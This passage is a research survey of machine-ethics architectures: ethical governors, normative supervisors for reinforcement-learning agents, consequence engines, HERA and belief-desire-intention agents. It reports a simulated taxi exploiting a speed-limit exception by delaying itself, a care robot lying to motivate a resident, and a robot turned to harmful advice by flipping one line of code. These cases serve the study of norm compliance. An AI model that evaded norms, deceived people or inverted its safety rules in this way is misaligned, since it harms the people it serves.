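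The adaptor's calculation of guilt has little in common with human guilt. In a simulated attack that killed two civilians and badly damaged a building, the two deaths added 2 points, exceeding the permitted level of deaths added 50, and the excess damage to the building added 25. The program then multiplied the total by 0.75 because the mission was of medium importance. A more important mission would have a smaller multiplier, so the same deaths would restrain the robot less. The weights were arbitrary placeholders, but the structure of the calculation makes the adaptor respond mainly to errors in prediction.

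*Algorithmic moral control of war robots* raises a different objection, calling the comparison with a steam engine "dangerously misleading" because it overlooks a conflict of interest for the robot's designer or operator. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, since an engine that runs too fast may destroy itself, but an army may have a reason to loosen the governor on its weapons.

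In an interview published by Fondazione Bassetti, Arkin argued that anyone who deliberately removed the laws of war from such a system and then used it would be committing a war crime, with a clear line of responsibility. That could deter some people, and the two-key rule would make secret changes harder. But a clear record of who was responsible helps only if someone is willing to prosecute, and it doesn't help the people already harmed.

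### Filtering a learning agent's moves

Arkin's controller followed instructions that people had written. A reinforcement-learning agent instead learns its behaviour by trial and error from rewards, so its designers may not know what it will propose. In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues add a filter to the control loop of a trained agent. The filter removes forbidden actions from the list of possible ones, and the agent chooses from the rest. Unlike a veto on a single proposal, this leaves the agent with its best permitted action, if there is one.

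The supervisor was tested on the game Pac-Man. The agent moves through a maze of 20 by 11 cells with 97 food pellets and two ghosts, one blue and one orange. It gets 10 points for each pellet, loses 1 point per step, gains 500 for clearing the maze and loses 500 if a ghost catches it. After the agent eats one of two power pellets, the ghosts become "scared" for a while, and it can eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts.

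The agent knows only positions and five actions (four directions and "stop"), so the norm needs additional rules to connect it to them. One of these rules treats moving north as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and could be in the cell to the north after the move. At each step, the supervisor does the following:

- It converts the positions into facts and passes them to a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical rules.
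- It removes every action that the theorem prover finds to be forbidden.
- If no action is left, it gives each one a score, equal to the number of norms the action complies with minus the number it violates, and keeps those with the highest score.
- The agent takes the remaining action with the highest expected reward.

The supervisor, which uses defeasible rules, also records each situation in which no action was permitted. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) replaced the theorem prover with DLV, another reasoning program, and evaluated it on 1,000 games. This suggests that the parts are fairly easy to swap.

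Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, ran longer tests. The agent in these results had learned from 250 games to hunt ghosts for points, and then played 1,000 games under each set of norms:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,607.6 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,209.9 | 0.023 / 0.02 |
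| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,343.8 | 0.00 / 0.79 |
| Eat no ghosts; avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28.4 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Eat no ghosts; avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175.0 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

The vegan norm reduced the number of ghosts eaten by about 98% and hardly affected how often the agent won. Its score fell mostly because it earned fewer points from eating ghosts. The supervisor was also fast enough for the game. The theorem prover took 1.1 milliseconds on average on a laptop, and the rare calculations of the lesser evil took about 46 milliseconds.

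Long tests can reveal violations that shorter ones miss. In the earlier experiment, a ghost-hunting agent played 100 games under the vegan norm and ate no ghosts. Over 1,000 games, the corresponding agent ate about 43. Nearly all the logged violations happened in a passage or corner with a scared ghost on each side, where even standing still could mean eating one. Neufeld and colleagues proved that the only other place a violation could happen was a dead end with a ghost at its mouth, which came up once in 2,000 games.

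The supervisor also couldn't detect one case. If the agent and the blue ghost reached a power pellet at the same moment, the ghost became scared and the agent ate the ghost immediately. The ghost hadn't been scared when the supervisor checked the move, so no norm forbade the move.

Extra norms against approaching the power pellets eliminated the violations by keeping the agent out of situations where it might have to break a norm, but they also made the agent play badly. It could never clear the maze when the forbidden areas also contained food, and it usually failed to win even when only the power pellets were off limits and winning was possible. The agent had learned to play without these norms, so it kept rating a forbidden move as the best one. When that move was blocked, its second choice was sometimes to stop, and it could stay in place until a ghost caught it.

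Another experiment shows how learning can make a filter less effective. Neufeld and colleagues permitted an agent that had violated the norm by eating one ghost to eat any number for the rest of the game. Over 1,000 games, the agent committed 55 violations and ate 97 ghosts. They attribute the increase to the extra rewards, which affected the agent's learning and led it into more situations where it couldn't avoid eating a ghost. The supervisor was still applying its rules correctly. Neufeld and colleagues conclude that designers should also consider connecting the norms to the learning process, for example by withholding rewards that come from a violation.

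### Putting norms into the training

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* used the supervisor during training as well as during play. Its learning method couldn't handle the full game, so the tests used a miniature Pac-Man game with one ghost. The norm was also more abstract, requiring Pac-Man to be benevolent, and further rules connected benevolence with not eating the ghost. In *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, Neufeld (2024) analyses which sets of norms these techniques can handle and proposes violation counting as a supplementary technique.

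The restraining bolt, named after a device in science fiction, also works through learning. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a learning agent and a separate authority that wants to limit it. Each extracts different features from the same world. In a care home, for example, the robot might track its position and battery, while the manager's bolt might track bedrooms and permissions. The authority writes its requirements in temporal logic, and the agent learns to pursue its own goals while conforming to those requirements as far as possible. This is weaker than a veto, because nothing blocks an action that the agent has wrongly learned to take.

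The original restraining bolt rewards compliance. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, penalise violations instead. This matters for contrary-to-duty obligations, such as leaving a bedroom after entering it uninvited. A robot rewarded for leaving could enter bedrooms just to collect the reward. If it is only penalised for violations, it does best by staying out. Their case studies include contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and obligations that involve time.

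*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* extends the idea with a pipeline called π-NoCCHIO, in which a program acts as judge during training. The thesis uses a self-driving taxi as its example. The judge contains a model of each interested party, such as the taxi company and the police, and each model supplies arguments about when a norm applies. For the norm against stopping on the road, the taxi company's model supplies the argument that taxis need to pick people up. This is defeated by the police model's argument that there is a parking space nearby. The norm therefore applies, and a taxi that has stopped on the road receives a violation signal of −1.

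The agent learns two separate estimates for each action, one of future reward and one of future violations. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then takes the one with the highest expected reward. Suppose the taxi is approaching a customer in a street with a limit of 50 km/h:

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | 1 |
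| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | 1 |

The taxi drives on at 50 km/h to the parking space. Because the two estimates stay separate, no reward can outweigh a violation, unlike in a design that subtracts a fixed penalty. The agent can also accept one violation now to avoid worse ones later. The thesis criticises the normative supervisor because a filter may allow a move that is legal now but makes a later violation unavoidable.

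The tests used a simulated taxi on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After 2 million learning steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi earned a reward of 77 out of a theoretical maximum of 79, without any violations. In another test, the program randomly switched off the exceptions to the speed limit to imitate a person intervening, and the taxi learned to comply. In a version that tolerated one violation, the taxi took a short cut across the pavement.

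The taxi also learned to exploit an exception. The speed limit didn't apply in the evening if the taxi had a passenger and was late. In one variant of the test, there was no penalty for waiting without a passenger, so the taxi waited until evening to collect its passenger and then drove fast. It achieved the maximum reward of 140.5 with no violations. The exception makes sense for a taxi delayed by traffic, but this taxi had caused the delay itself. The thesis calls this norm avoidance. A filter that checked only the current moment would have allowed it too, because the exception did apply by the evening.

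Another drawback of training is that the agent learns about violations by committing them, which is harmless in a simulator but would do harm on a real street. The thesis also suggests removing the parties' models after training to protect their private information. This makes the taxi run faster, but leaves no judge on board to catch violations that the agent fails to predict.

### A risk score for a robot arm

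Arkin's governor and the normative supervisor both need people to write the norms as logical rules. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, use a language model for the judgement instead. Their governor reads a description of a robot arm's task. DistilBERT, a small language model, estimates the probability p that the task is unsafe, after training on everyday descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The governor then calculates a risk score:

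R = 0.6 × p + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

Uncertainty is 1 minus the probability of the more likely verdict, and variance measures how far apart the two verdicts' probabilities are. If R is below a threshold, the arm does the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

The last two terms, uncertainty and variance, largely cancel out. Uncertainty is highest when the model gives "safe" and "unsafe" equal probability, which is where variance is zero, and variance is highest when the model is most confident. The score therefore mostly follows p and adds little caution when the model's confidence is low.

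On examples held back from training, the model correctly classified 1,173 acceptable cases and 866 unsafe ones. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable cases and missed 419 unsafe ones. Its accuracy was about 73%, but the errors matter more because it missed almost a third of the unsafe cases. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the governor as a conservative safety filter. Such a filter should make most of its errors by stopping harmless tasks, but more than half of this model's errors were missed unsafe cases.

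The model also overfitted its training examples. Its error on them fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05, while its error on the held-back examples rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. More data or stopping training earlier might help with that, but the governor would still score a description rather than the scene itself. It gives "Hand the scissors to the nurse" the same score whether the nurse is waiting for them or has her back turned.

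The robot-arm tests used simulated task descriptions, and trials on real robots are planned. Arkin's aircraft, the Pac-Man agents and the taxi were also simulated, so none of these results comes from a physical robot. The simulators also supplied facts directly to Arkin's governor, the supervisor and the π-NoCCHIO judge.

### What a veto cannot do

A veto can't supply a good action to replace the one it blocks. When Arkin's governor blocks an attack because of a prohibition, it can request another plan, but the result then depends on the planner. The normative supervisor does better by passing on every permitted move, but it can't add moves to the list. The stranded Pac-Man had many legal moves but no useful way to rank them.

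Obligations don't remove this limit. Arkin's governor includes them, but tests them only after the controller has proposed an attack. That suits a weapon, which people generally want to do nothing unless there is a good reason to use it. It would not suit the care-home robot, because the governor would have nothing to examine if the controller never proposed delivering the tablets.

A veto also requires a safe fallback. An armed aircraft can usually hold fire safely, but a robot arm that is steadying someone on the stairs could cause a fall by moving to a "safe position". The Pac-Man supervisor handles this better than the other filters because it checks "stop" like any other action and, when every action breaks a norm, chooses the least bad one. But this approach wouldn't send a robot to help a resident who had collapsed unless going to help was already on its list of possible actions.

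Some harm comes from a series of actions, none of which is wrong by itself. A robot may ask a resident whether she has taken her tablets, but asking twenty times in a morning is harassment. Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, argue that governors mostly judge single actions or short plans and so miss violations that build up gradually. They propose keeping a running total of departures from the norms and correcting actions instead of blocking them. Their filter chooses the action u that minimises:

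(u − proposed action)² + η × violation

where η sets the strength of the correction. Suppose a robot proposes to drive at 1.2 metres per second past residents, where the limit is 0.8, and the violation is the amount by which it exceeds the limit. With η at 0.4, the filter slows the robot to 1.0. With η at 0.8 or more, it slows the robot to exactly 0.8. A veto would simply have stopped it in the corridor.

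The correction keeps the robot useful, but a weak setting leaves the robot over the limit, so the filter doesn't guarantee compliance as a strict veto would. It also works best for quantities such as speed, where a small adjustment usually leaves the robot doing the same task. A small adjustment can't turn "fetch the cup" into "help the person on the floor". To make that switch, the robot needs a controller that already includes helping among its options, or a separate layer that can generate new actions.

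## Predicting who will be harmed and choosing accordingly

To step in before someone gets hurt, a robot has to predict what will happen if it doesn't. A consequence engine simulates the outcome of each possible action and ranks the actions by predicted harm. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built one for a small wheeled robot.

### Scoring each possible action

The engine is a robot simulator that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller. It contains a model of the surroundings, of the robot and of anyone else nearby. In each cycle, it does the following:

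1. It reads the current position and heading of everyone in the scene.
2. It simulates one possible action and predicts where everyone will end up.
3. It scores the danger to each party, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.
4. It repeats this for every other action, applies a rule to the scores and passes the result to the controller.

Winfield and colleagues give the example of a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole. A low-speed collision between them scores 4, and falling into the hole scores 10:

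| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

Under the rule, if the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here the person's scores differ, and the lowest is 4, so the robot goes right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. If she were in no danger whatever the robot did, all her scores would be 0, and the robot would go left or stand still.

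The rule puts the person's safety before the robot's, however much harm the robot would suffer. *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025) describes the chosen action slightly differently, as the one with the lowest combined score. In this example both descriptions lead to the same action, because going right totals 8 and every other action totals at least 10. They would lead to different actions if going right still stopped the person but sent the robot into the hole. The total would then be 14, and a robot that minimised the total would let the person fall.

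The engine also accounts only for harms that someone has scored. A care-home robot with this rule would enter a bedroom uninvited to prevent a minor bump unless a programmer had also scored the intrusion as a harm.

### Trials with one and two people in danger

Winfield and colleagues tested the engine on an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a square that existed only in the robot's data. Other e-pucks stood in for people. They couldn't detect the hole and drove straight towards it, but they swerved to avoid collisions, so the robot could save one by getting in its way.

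Every half second, the engine tested about 30 actions, each a point on a grid that the robot could drive to. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each half second it could simulate 300 seconds, enough to look ten seconds ahead for every action. This was too much for the e-puck's own computer, so the engine ran on a laptop. Tracking cameras supplied the positions, and the team had programmed the arena's layout in advance.

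When the robot was alone, it avoided the hole in every run. When a second e-puck stood in for a person, the robot left its route, headed that e-puck off and then continued to its goal, again in every run. The team then sent two stand-ins towards the hole from equal distances. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also titled *Towards an Ethical Robot*, gives the results for 33 runs. The robot saved one stand-in in 16 runs and both in 3. It saved neither in the other 14 (42%), although there was enough time to save at least one.

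### Dithering and how to stop it

In the videos, the robot set off towards one e-puck, turned towards the other almost immediately, and lost so much time that it reached neither. Winfield calls this dithering and explains that the engine runs continuously, so the robot can change its decision every half second.

Each cycle starts afresh from the current positions, and the scores don't favour a rescue that the robot has already begun. When two people are in equal danger, a tiny difference in position or timing can make one rescue score higher in one cycle and the other score higher in the next. The successful runs also came from small differences. Sometimes the engine detected danger to one e-puck slightly earlier, and the robot got far enough to finish that rescue.

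The lack of memory is useful when only one person is in danger. The engine predicts people's movements as if they kept a constant speed and direction, which they never quite do, and recalculating from scratch each time corrects the error as the robot gets closer. A good remedy would therefore keep updating the predictions but make the choice harder to reverse.

Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two e-pucks because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That is a good reason not to program a preference for, say, younger people, but a weaker reason to let the robot keep switching, because a robot can choose at random and stick to its choice without preferring anyone. A commenter on Winfield's post pointed out that the robots in one of Isaac Asimov's novels do this.

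Another remedy is to ignore small differences. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) describes a later robot that enforces the best option only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best, where most scores lie between 0 and 1. This keeps noise from causing needless switching. In a balanced dilemma, though, the two rescues would score about the same, so the robot might attempt neither.

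The robot would do better to compare each alternative with the rescue already under way. If the current rescue scored 0.6, the robot would continue it when an alternative scored 0.7, but switch when one scored 0.85. It would also need to abandon a rescue that had become impossible. Otherwise, it might follow one person to the edge of the hole while it still had time to save the other.

### An ethical layer for humanoid robots

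Vanderelst and Winfield applied the same idea to NAO robots, which are humanoids about 60 cm tall. One NAO played the human. The other had an ethical layer, a separate program that simulates the controller's options and can override its choice. The arena contained two tables, and the experimenters designated one as dangerous.

About once a second, the layer inferred from the direction of the human's gaze which table the human was walking to. It then considered up to five destinations for the robot: the two tables and three points where it could block the human's path. For each destination, it simulated both robots walking in straight lines and stopping if they came within half a metre of each other. It then converted each one's final distance from the danger, d metres, into a safety score:

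safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Ending up at the dangerous table scores 0.08, and ending up half a metre away scores 0.92.

The layer's rules came from Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow a human to come to harm. It must obey humans unless that conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. Vanderelst and Winfield used these fictional laws as a demonstration and gave them no special status. Four experiments tested the order of priority:

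| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its goal is the dangerous table, and the human stays still | Went to the safe table instead |
| The human orders it to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| The human walks towards the dangerous table | Blocked the human's path, then went to its own goal |
| The human orders it to the safe table, then walks towards the dangerous one | Blocked the human's path, then obeyed |

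In the third experiment, the robot came closer to the danger than the human did, so it put the human's safety first. However, the formula that ranks the actions doesn't guarantee this priority. An action's value equals the human's safety score if that score is 0.75 or less, but above 0.75 the value depends on the robot's own safety and on whether the robot obeys any order.

When there is no order, an action that leaves the human at 0.7 and the robot unharmed is worth 0.7, while one that raises the human to 0.9 but leaves the robot at 0.1 is worth no more than 0.1. The robot would choose the first action and protect itself at the human's expense, contrary to the first law. None of the four experiments tested a case like this.

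In a preprint of the same work, Vanderelst and Winfield report another behaviour they hadn't foreseen, even though they had written every rule themselves. In a test with two humans walking to different tables, both dangerous, the robot always went to the slower walker, who was further from danger. It would have been more sensible to stop the person closer to danger first and then try to reach the other. The layer chose the single action with the highest total safety score, and stopping the slower walker scored higher, probably because the robot could stop that person further from the table. The layer had no way to value a first rescue that left time for a second.

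### Planning a rescue and recording the reasons

The e-puck's controller offered every point on a grid as a possible action, which is practical only in a small, simple space. In 2019, Bremner and colleagues published a version of the ethical layer that can create its own options, so it can start a rescue that the controller never proposed. It first simulates the tasks that the controller proposes. If all of them would leave the human too close to danger, a planner adds three more, one for the earliest point on the human's path that the robot can reach in time and two for points further along.

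Bremner and colleagues also replaced the single value for each action with an ordered list of questions. The program compares two tasks on the first question and moves on only if they tie:

1. Which task keeps the human further from danger?
2. If the human has given an order, which task brings the robot closer to carrying it out?
3. Which task keeps the robot further from danger?
4. If the human is far from danger, which task gives the robot longer to wait at the meeting point? If the human is close to danger, which involves less walking?

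Two tasks tie if both are good enough. With a threshold of 1.5 metres, for example, a task that keeps the human 1.6 metres from danger ties with one that keeps the human 2 metres away, and the program uses the later questions to choose between them. The robot's safety can never outweigh a real difference in the human's safety, which fixes the flaw in the earlier formula. But setting the threshold is now an ethical decision as well as a technical one, because it determines how much extra risk to the human the program ignores.

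The team ran five experiments with NAO robots and describes one representative trial of each. The first four repeated the earlier tests with the fourth question switched off, and the robot followed Asimov's order of priority each time. In one, the human ordered the robot to go to the dangerous table and then walked towards the table too. The robot blocked the human's path and then went to the table, because obeying an order ranks above its own safety.

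The rescues went less smoothly than in simulation. The robot misjudged walking times and reached the human from the side instead of waiting on the path, but it still succeeded because it updated its plan about once a second. In the fifth experiment, the team switched on the fourth question, so the robot chose a meeting point where it would have longer to wait. It met the human squarely on the path, but much closer to the danger. The extra waiting time made the interception more dependable but left less room for error if it failed. The team had also cut the danger threshold from 1.5 metres to 1 metre to make the rule work in a small arena.

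The layer keeps a timestamped log of the positions, options, scores, beliefs and rules it used. Bremner and colleagues call this log an ethical black box, after the flight recorders in aircraft. After a failed rescue, an investigator could use it to find out whether the robot predicted the wrong path or predicted correctly but compared its options badly. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield conceded that the earlier robot couldn't justify its decisions afterwards. The log at least lets people reconstruct a robot's reasons. The ordered questions also suit model checking better than a single number does.

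The planner works only for this type of emergency. If a resident has already fallen, the robot has no path to block, so designers would have to write another method for fetching help. The simulation also assumes that people walk straight to a known object, which is reasonable for a NAO programmed to do so but not for a confused resident. Bremner and colleagues suggest using machine learning to find plans for a wider range of situations.

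### Judging one action by several principles

All these robots judge actions by their consequences. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, whom Winfield quotes in the Robohub article, accepted that the e-puck was ethical in a limited sense because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. But this doesn't mean the robot can choose the right action all things considered.

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, by Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, describes HERA ("hybrid ethical reasoning agents"), software that evaluates the same action by several principles. It uses a causal model that somebody supplies, rather than simulating movement. The model lists the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, how good or bad each consequence is and what the agent intends.

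One of their examples is a care robot that wants Mr Smith to exercise. It tells him that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him, which is a lie. The lie gives him a false belief, worth −1. The belief motivates him, so he exercises and becomes healthy, which is worth +5. Without the lie he stays unhealthy, worth −5. HERA applies three principles:

- **Utilitarian:** an action is permissible if no alternative has a higher total value. Lying comes to 4, well above telling the truth, so the robot may lie.
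- **Pareto:** an action is forbidden only if an alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Lying is better for Mr Smith's health and honesty is better for his beliefs, so the robot may do either.
- **Double effect:** harm is acceptable as a side effect of doing good but not as a means to it. The action must also not be bad in itself, the agent must intend some good and no harm, and the good must outweigh the harm. The false belief is the means of making Mr Smith healthy, so the robot may not lie.

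To identify a means, HERA removes one consequence from the model and checks whether another disappears. Without the false belief, Mr Smith wouldn't exercise or become healthy. Lindner and colleagues also applied the principles to a trolley and a sinking boat:

| Choice | Utilitarian | Pareto | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert a trolley from five people to one | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
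| Leave the trolley alone | Forbidden | Permitted | Not applicable |
| Throw one person off a sinking boat to save three | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Let the boat sink with all four | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Lie to Mr Smith | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Tell him the truth | Forbidden | Permitted | Not applicable |

The double-effect verdict on the boat may seem surprising. The person would have drowned anyway, so under HERA's test, throwing him overboard doesn't cause his death. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that more elaborate definitions of causation exist. Their definition is easy to compute, but it excuses a robot for any death that would have happened anyway.

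HERA doesn't choose which principle is correct. More people may accept an action if all the principles permit it, and the robot can pause and ask when they disagree. This would suit the care home, where the robot could ask staff before lying to anyone. IMMANUEL, a robot that runs HERA, explains its verdicts aloud, for instance that a lie is forbidden because it uses a bad means.

HERA can also represent uncertainty about what people value. In a deliberately absurd example, a robot doesn't know whether people think cakes are good or bad, or whether they think deaths are good or bad. It starts with 25% confidence in each of the four combinations. It then observes someone praising a cake and someone condemning a death, and assumes that each reaction is four times more likely if it matches the true value than if it doesn't. These observations raise its confidence that cakes are good and deaths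 are bad to 64%, and its confidence that the utilitarian principle permits baking a cake instead of killing people from 50% to 80%.

The causal model is HERA's main weakness, because somebody has to build one for each situation. It also doesn't represent who suffers each harm, so it can't determine whether the people harmed also get some benefit in return. A consequence engine provides some of what HERA lacks, because it predicts outcomes from the scene itself. The two approaches could complement each other, but a simulator that predicts collisions would help little in predicting how Mr Smith will react to a lie.

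### Changing one line of code

A robot that can predict how to help someone can also predict how to harm them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) demonstrated this with a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two buttons on the floor replaced the cups, and one NAO again played the human. The other NAO, its assistant, knew which button was correct.

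The assistant could do nothing, go to either button or point to either button. Its ethical layer predicted where both robots would end up after each action, on the assumption that the human would follow any advice. It gave each robot a score that rose with its distance from the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield's 2016 preprint of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* gives the line of code that turns these scores into a value for each action:

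| Robot | Value of an action | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | the human's score | Pointed out the correct button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | its own score | Went to the correct button itself, sometimes blocking the human |
| Aggressive | minus the human's score | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the correct one |

Suppose the human is walking to the correct button. The human's score will be about 1 if the robot does nothing and about 0.08 if it points to the wrong button. The ethical robot chooses the action with the higher score, so it stays still. The aggressive robot uses the same simulation and predictions but reverses the sign of the scores. It compares −1 with −0.08, chooses −0.08 and gives the bad advice.

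### The dispute over building ethical robots

Winfield became less optimistic about ethical robots over time. In *Ethical robots*, he argued that people should try to build them because the benefits far outweighed the hazards. The 2016 preprint still advocated ethical robots but called for legislation to prevent their misuse. The 2018 version expressed serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into robots whose mistakes could kill, such as driverless cars. In *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, Winfield wrote that two years earlier he had thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but was no longer sure.

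Vanderelst and Winfield argue that an ethical robot needs to understand people's goals, preferences and weaknesses, and that anyone who can change its objective can use that understanding against them. They describe three ways this could happen. A manufacturer could secretly program the robot to exploit its customers. An owner or engineer could choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. Worst of all, hackers could change the rules in a whole fleet of cars at once.

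Fixed rules would remove the risk from adjustable settings, and encryption would make hacking harder. A robot could also check its rules with a secure server and run without its ethical layer if the check failed. Vanderelst and Winfield doubt that these measures would stop a determined attacker who could steal the keys.

The experiment convincingly shows how little an attacker would need to change, but not how easily an attacker could gain access. An attacker who can rewrite a robot's code could also make a robot without an ethical layer dangerous. Vanderelst and Winfield accept this, but argue that doing so would be much harder, because explicit ethics concentrates the robot's behaviour in a few rules. That is plausible for the shell-game assistant, which predicts the human's choices only for its ethical layer. It is less convincing for a driverless car, which would lose a convenient target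 for attackers if it had no ethical layer, but would still have to predict where pedestrians will go to avoid hitting them.

The danger also depends on the design. Reversing a ranking makes a robot search for the most harmful option. A veto such as Arkin's governor is less useful to an attacker, since even a reversed veto can only pass actions that the controller proposes. For a machine that can kill, this may be a good reason to prefer a veto, although the machine would then be unable to plan a rescue. Vanderelst and Winfield don't estimate how much harm working ethical robots might prevent, so their argument supports caution more strongly than a ban.

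Another reply, from Conscious Entities' *Do We Need Ethical AI?* (2019), is that we will probably never need robots with a real ethical sense, but that trying to build them may teach us something about ethics. Work on the laboratory robots has already done this on a small scale. For example, it showed that a rule that seemed to put human safety first could send help to the person in least danger.

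For now, the dispute is mainly about future machines. Winfield wrote in 2025 that no ethical robots were in real-world use and that none seemed likely for some years. *How to build nice robots*, a doctoral thesis by Stenseke (2025), proposes a design based on virtue ethics. Winfield has helped draft standards for people who build robots, and he discussed new standards on ethics and transparency in Robohub's *Robot Talk Episode 148* (2026).

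## Weighing norms against goals in belief-desire-intention agents

Winfield's rescue robot dithered because its program kept no record of the rescue it had begun. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps such a record in its intentions. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) explains that the agent sticks to its intentions while conditions hold instead of replanning after every small change. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) says his work treats humans as planning agents.

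Commitment makes a robot steadier, but it also makes norms harder to follow, because the robot may already be committed to a goal when it finds out that pursuing it would break a rule. Bremner and colleagues used BDI code in a layer that checks another controller. In the designs below, the BDI agent chooses actions itself, so it needs a way to weigh a norm against what it already wants or intends.

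### Adding norms to the reasoning cycle

An ordinary BDI agent updates its beliefs, commits to some of its desires and picks plans from a library. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) describes a plan as a recipe for bringing about some state of affairs, with a condition that must hold before the agent can start it. In *Normative rational agents*, Tufiş and Ganascia add norms to this cycle at several points.

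Suppose a care-home manager tells a robot to keep out of any room with a red card on the door until the card comes down. The program would handle the message like this:

1. It recognises the message as a norm and stores it in a list of norms in force. The robot has the norm on record but hasn't adopted it.
2. When the robot sees a red card on room 12, the program creates a specific ban on entering room 12.
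3. It checks the ban against the other active norms and against the plans for the robot's current intentions.
4. If nothing clashes, it adds a desire to stay out of room 12. If something does, it compares the consequences of complying and not complying, then adopts the norm or breaks it.
5. It commits to goals and chooses plans as usual, with the new desire among the others.

Turning a norm into a desire lets the rest of the BDI program stay mostly unchanged, but the list of desires no longer shows which ones the robot could freely drop and which matter to somebody else.

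Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, distinguish three sources of motivation. In their terms, desires arise inside the agent, obligations are commitments to particular others, usually with a penalty attached, and norms are the more stable rules of a group. In their example, a software agent has $50 to buy one book but ends up committed to paying $40 to Amazon, $35 to an eBay seller and $28 to a broker called El Cheapo. Cancelling the Amazon order may cost $10.

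The desire to save money favours El Cheapo, at $38 including the cancellation fee. The penalties favour Amazon, because it is the only deal that costs money to cancel. A norm that puts public commitments first favours eBay, at $45, because breaking a promise there damages the buyer's public reputation. Dignum and colleagues use preference orderings to settle such conflicts, but they solve only some simple cases.

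### Social, selfish and stable agents

In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) make the order of an agent's components the main design decision. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each of these four components is a set of rules of the form "if a, then b". The program starts with the agent's observations and adds conclusions one at a time. It can use a rule only if the "if" part is already among the conclusions and the "then" part doesn't contradict any of them. Earlier conclusions therefore block later ones that contradict them, so the order of the components settles the conflicts between them.

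After each new conclusion, the program returns to the belief rules to work out what follows from it before trying another obligation, intention or desire. When no more rules apply, a planner turns the conclusions into actions.

Four components can stand in 24 orders. Broersen and colleagues consider the six that put beliefs first, because an agent that ranked its desires above its beliefs would be guilty of wishful thinking. They name the types of agent after the order of the rest:

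- **Social:** obligations come before desires (BOID, BODI and BIOD).
- **Selfish:** desires come before obligations (BDIO, BDOI and BIDO).
- **Stable:** intentions come before both (BIOD and BIDO).

The types overlap, so a BIOD agent is both social and stable. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) uses "stable" more loosely, for any of the six orders in which intentions come before desires.

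In the care home, suppose the robot has agreed to fetch the cup and nobody has answered the bedroom door. It could have these rules:

- Belief: if the robot fetches the cup, it enters the bedroom.
- Belief: if the robot doesn't enter, it doesn't fetch the cup.
- Obligation: if there is no permission, the robot doesn't enter.
- Intention: the robot fetches the cup.

Under BIOD, the program starts with the observation that there is no permission. Neither belief rule applies yet, so it moves on to the intention and adds "fetch the cup". The first belief rule then adds "enter the bedroom". The obligation contradicts that conclusion, so the program can't apply the obligation, and the robot enters the bedroom.

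Under BOID, the program reaches the obligation first and adds "don't enter". The second belief rule then adds "don't fetch the cup", which rules out the intention, so the robot stays outside.

The robot that walks in uninvited is, by Broersen and colleagues' definition, a social agent. It breaks the bedroom norm only because it had accepted the job before it reached the door. The result also depends on where the programmer stores the assistant's command:

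| "Fetch the cup" is stored as | BIOD | BOID | BIDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intention | Enters | Stays out | Enters |
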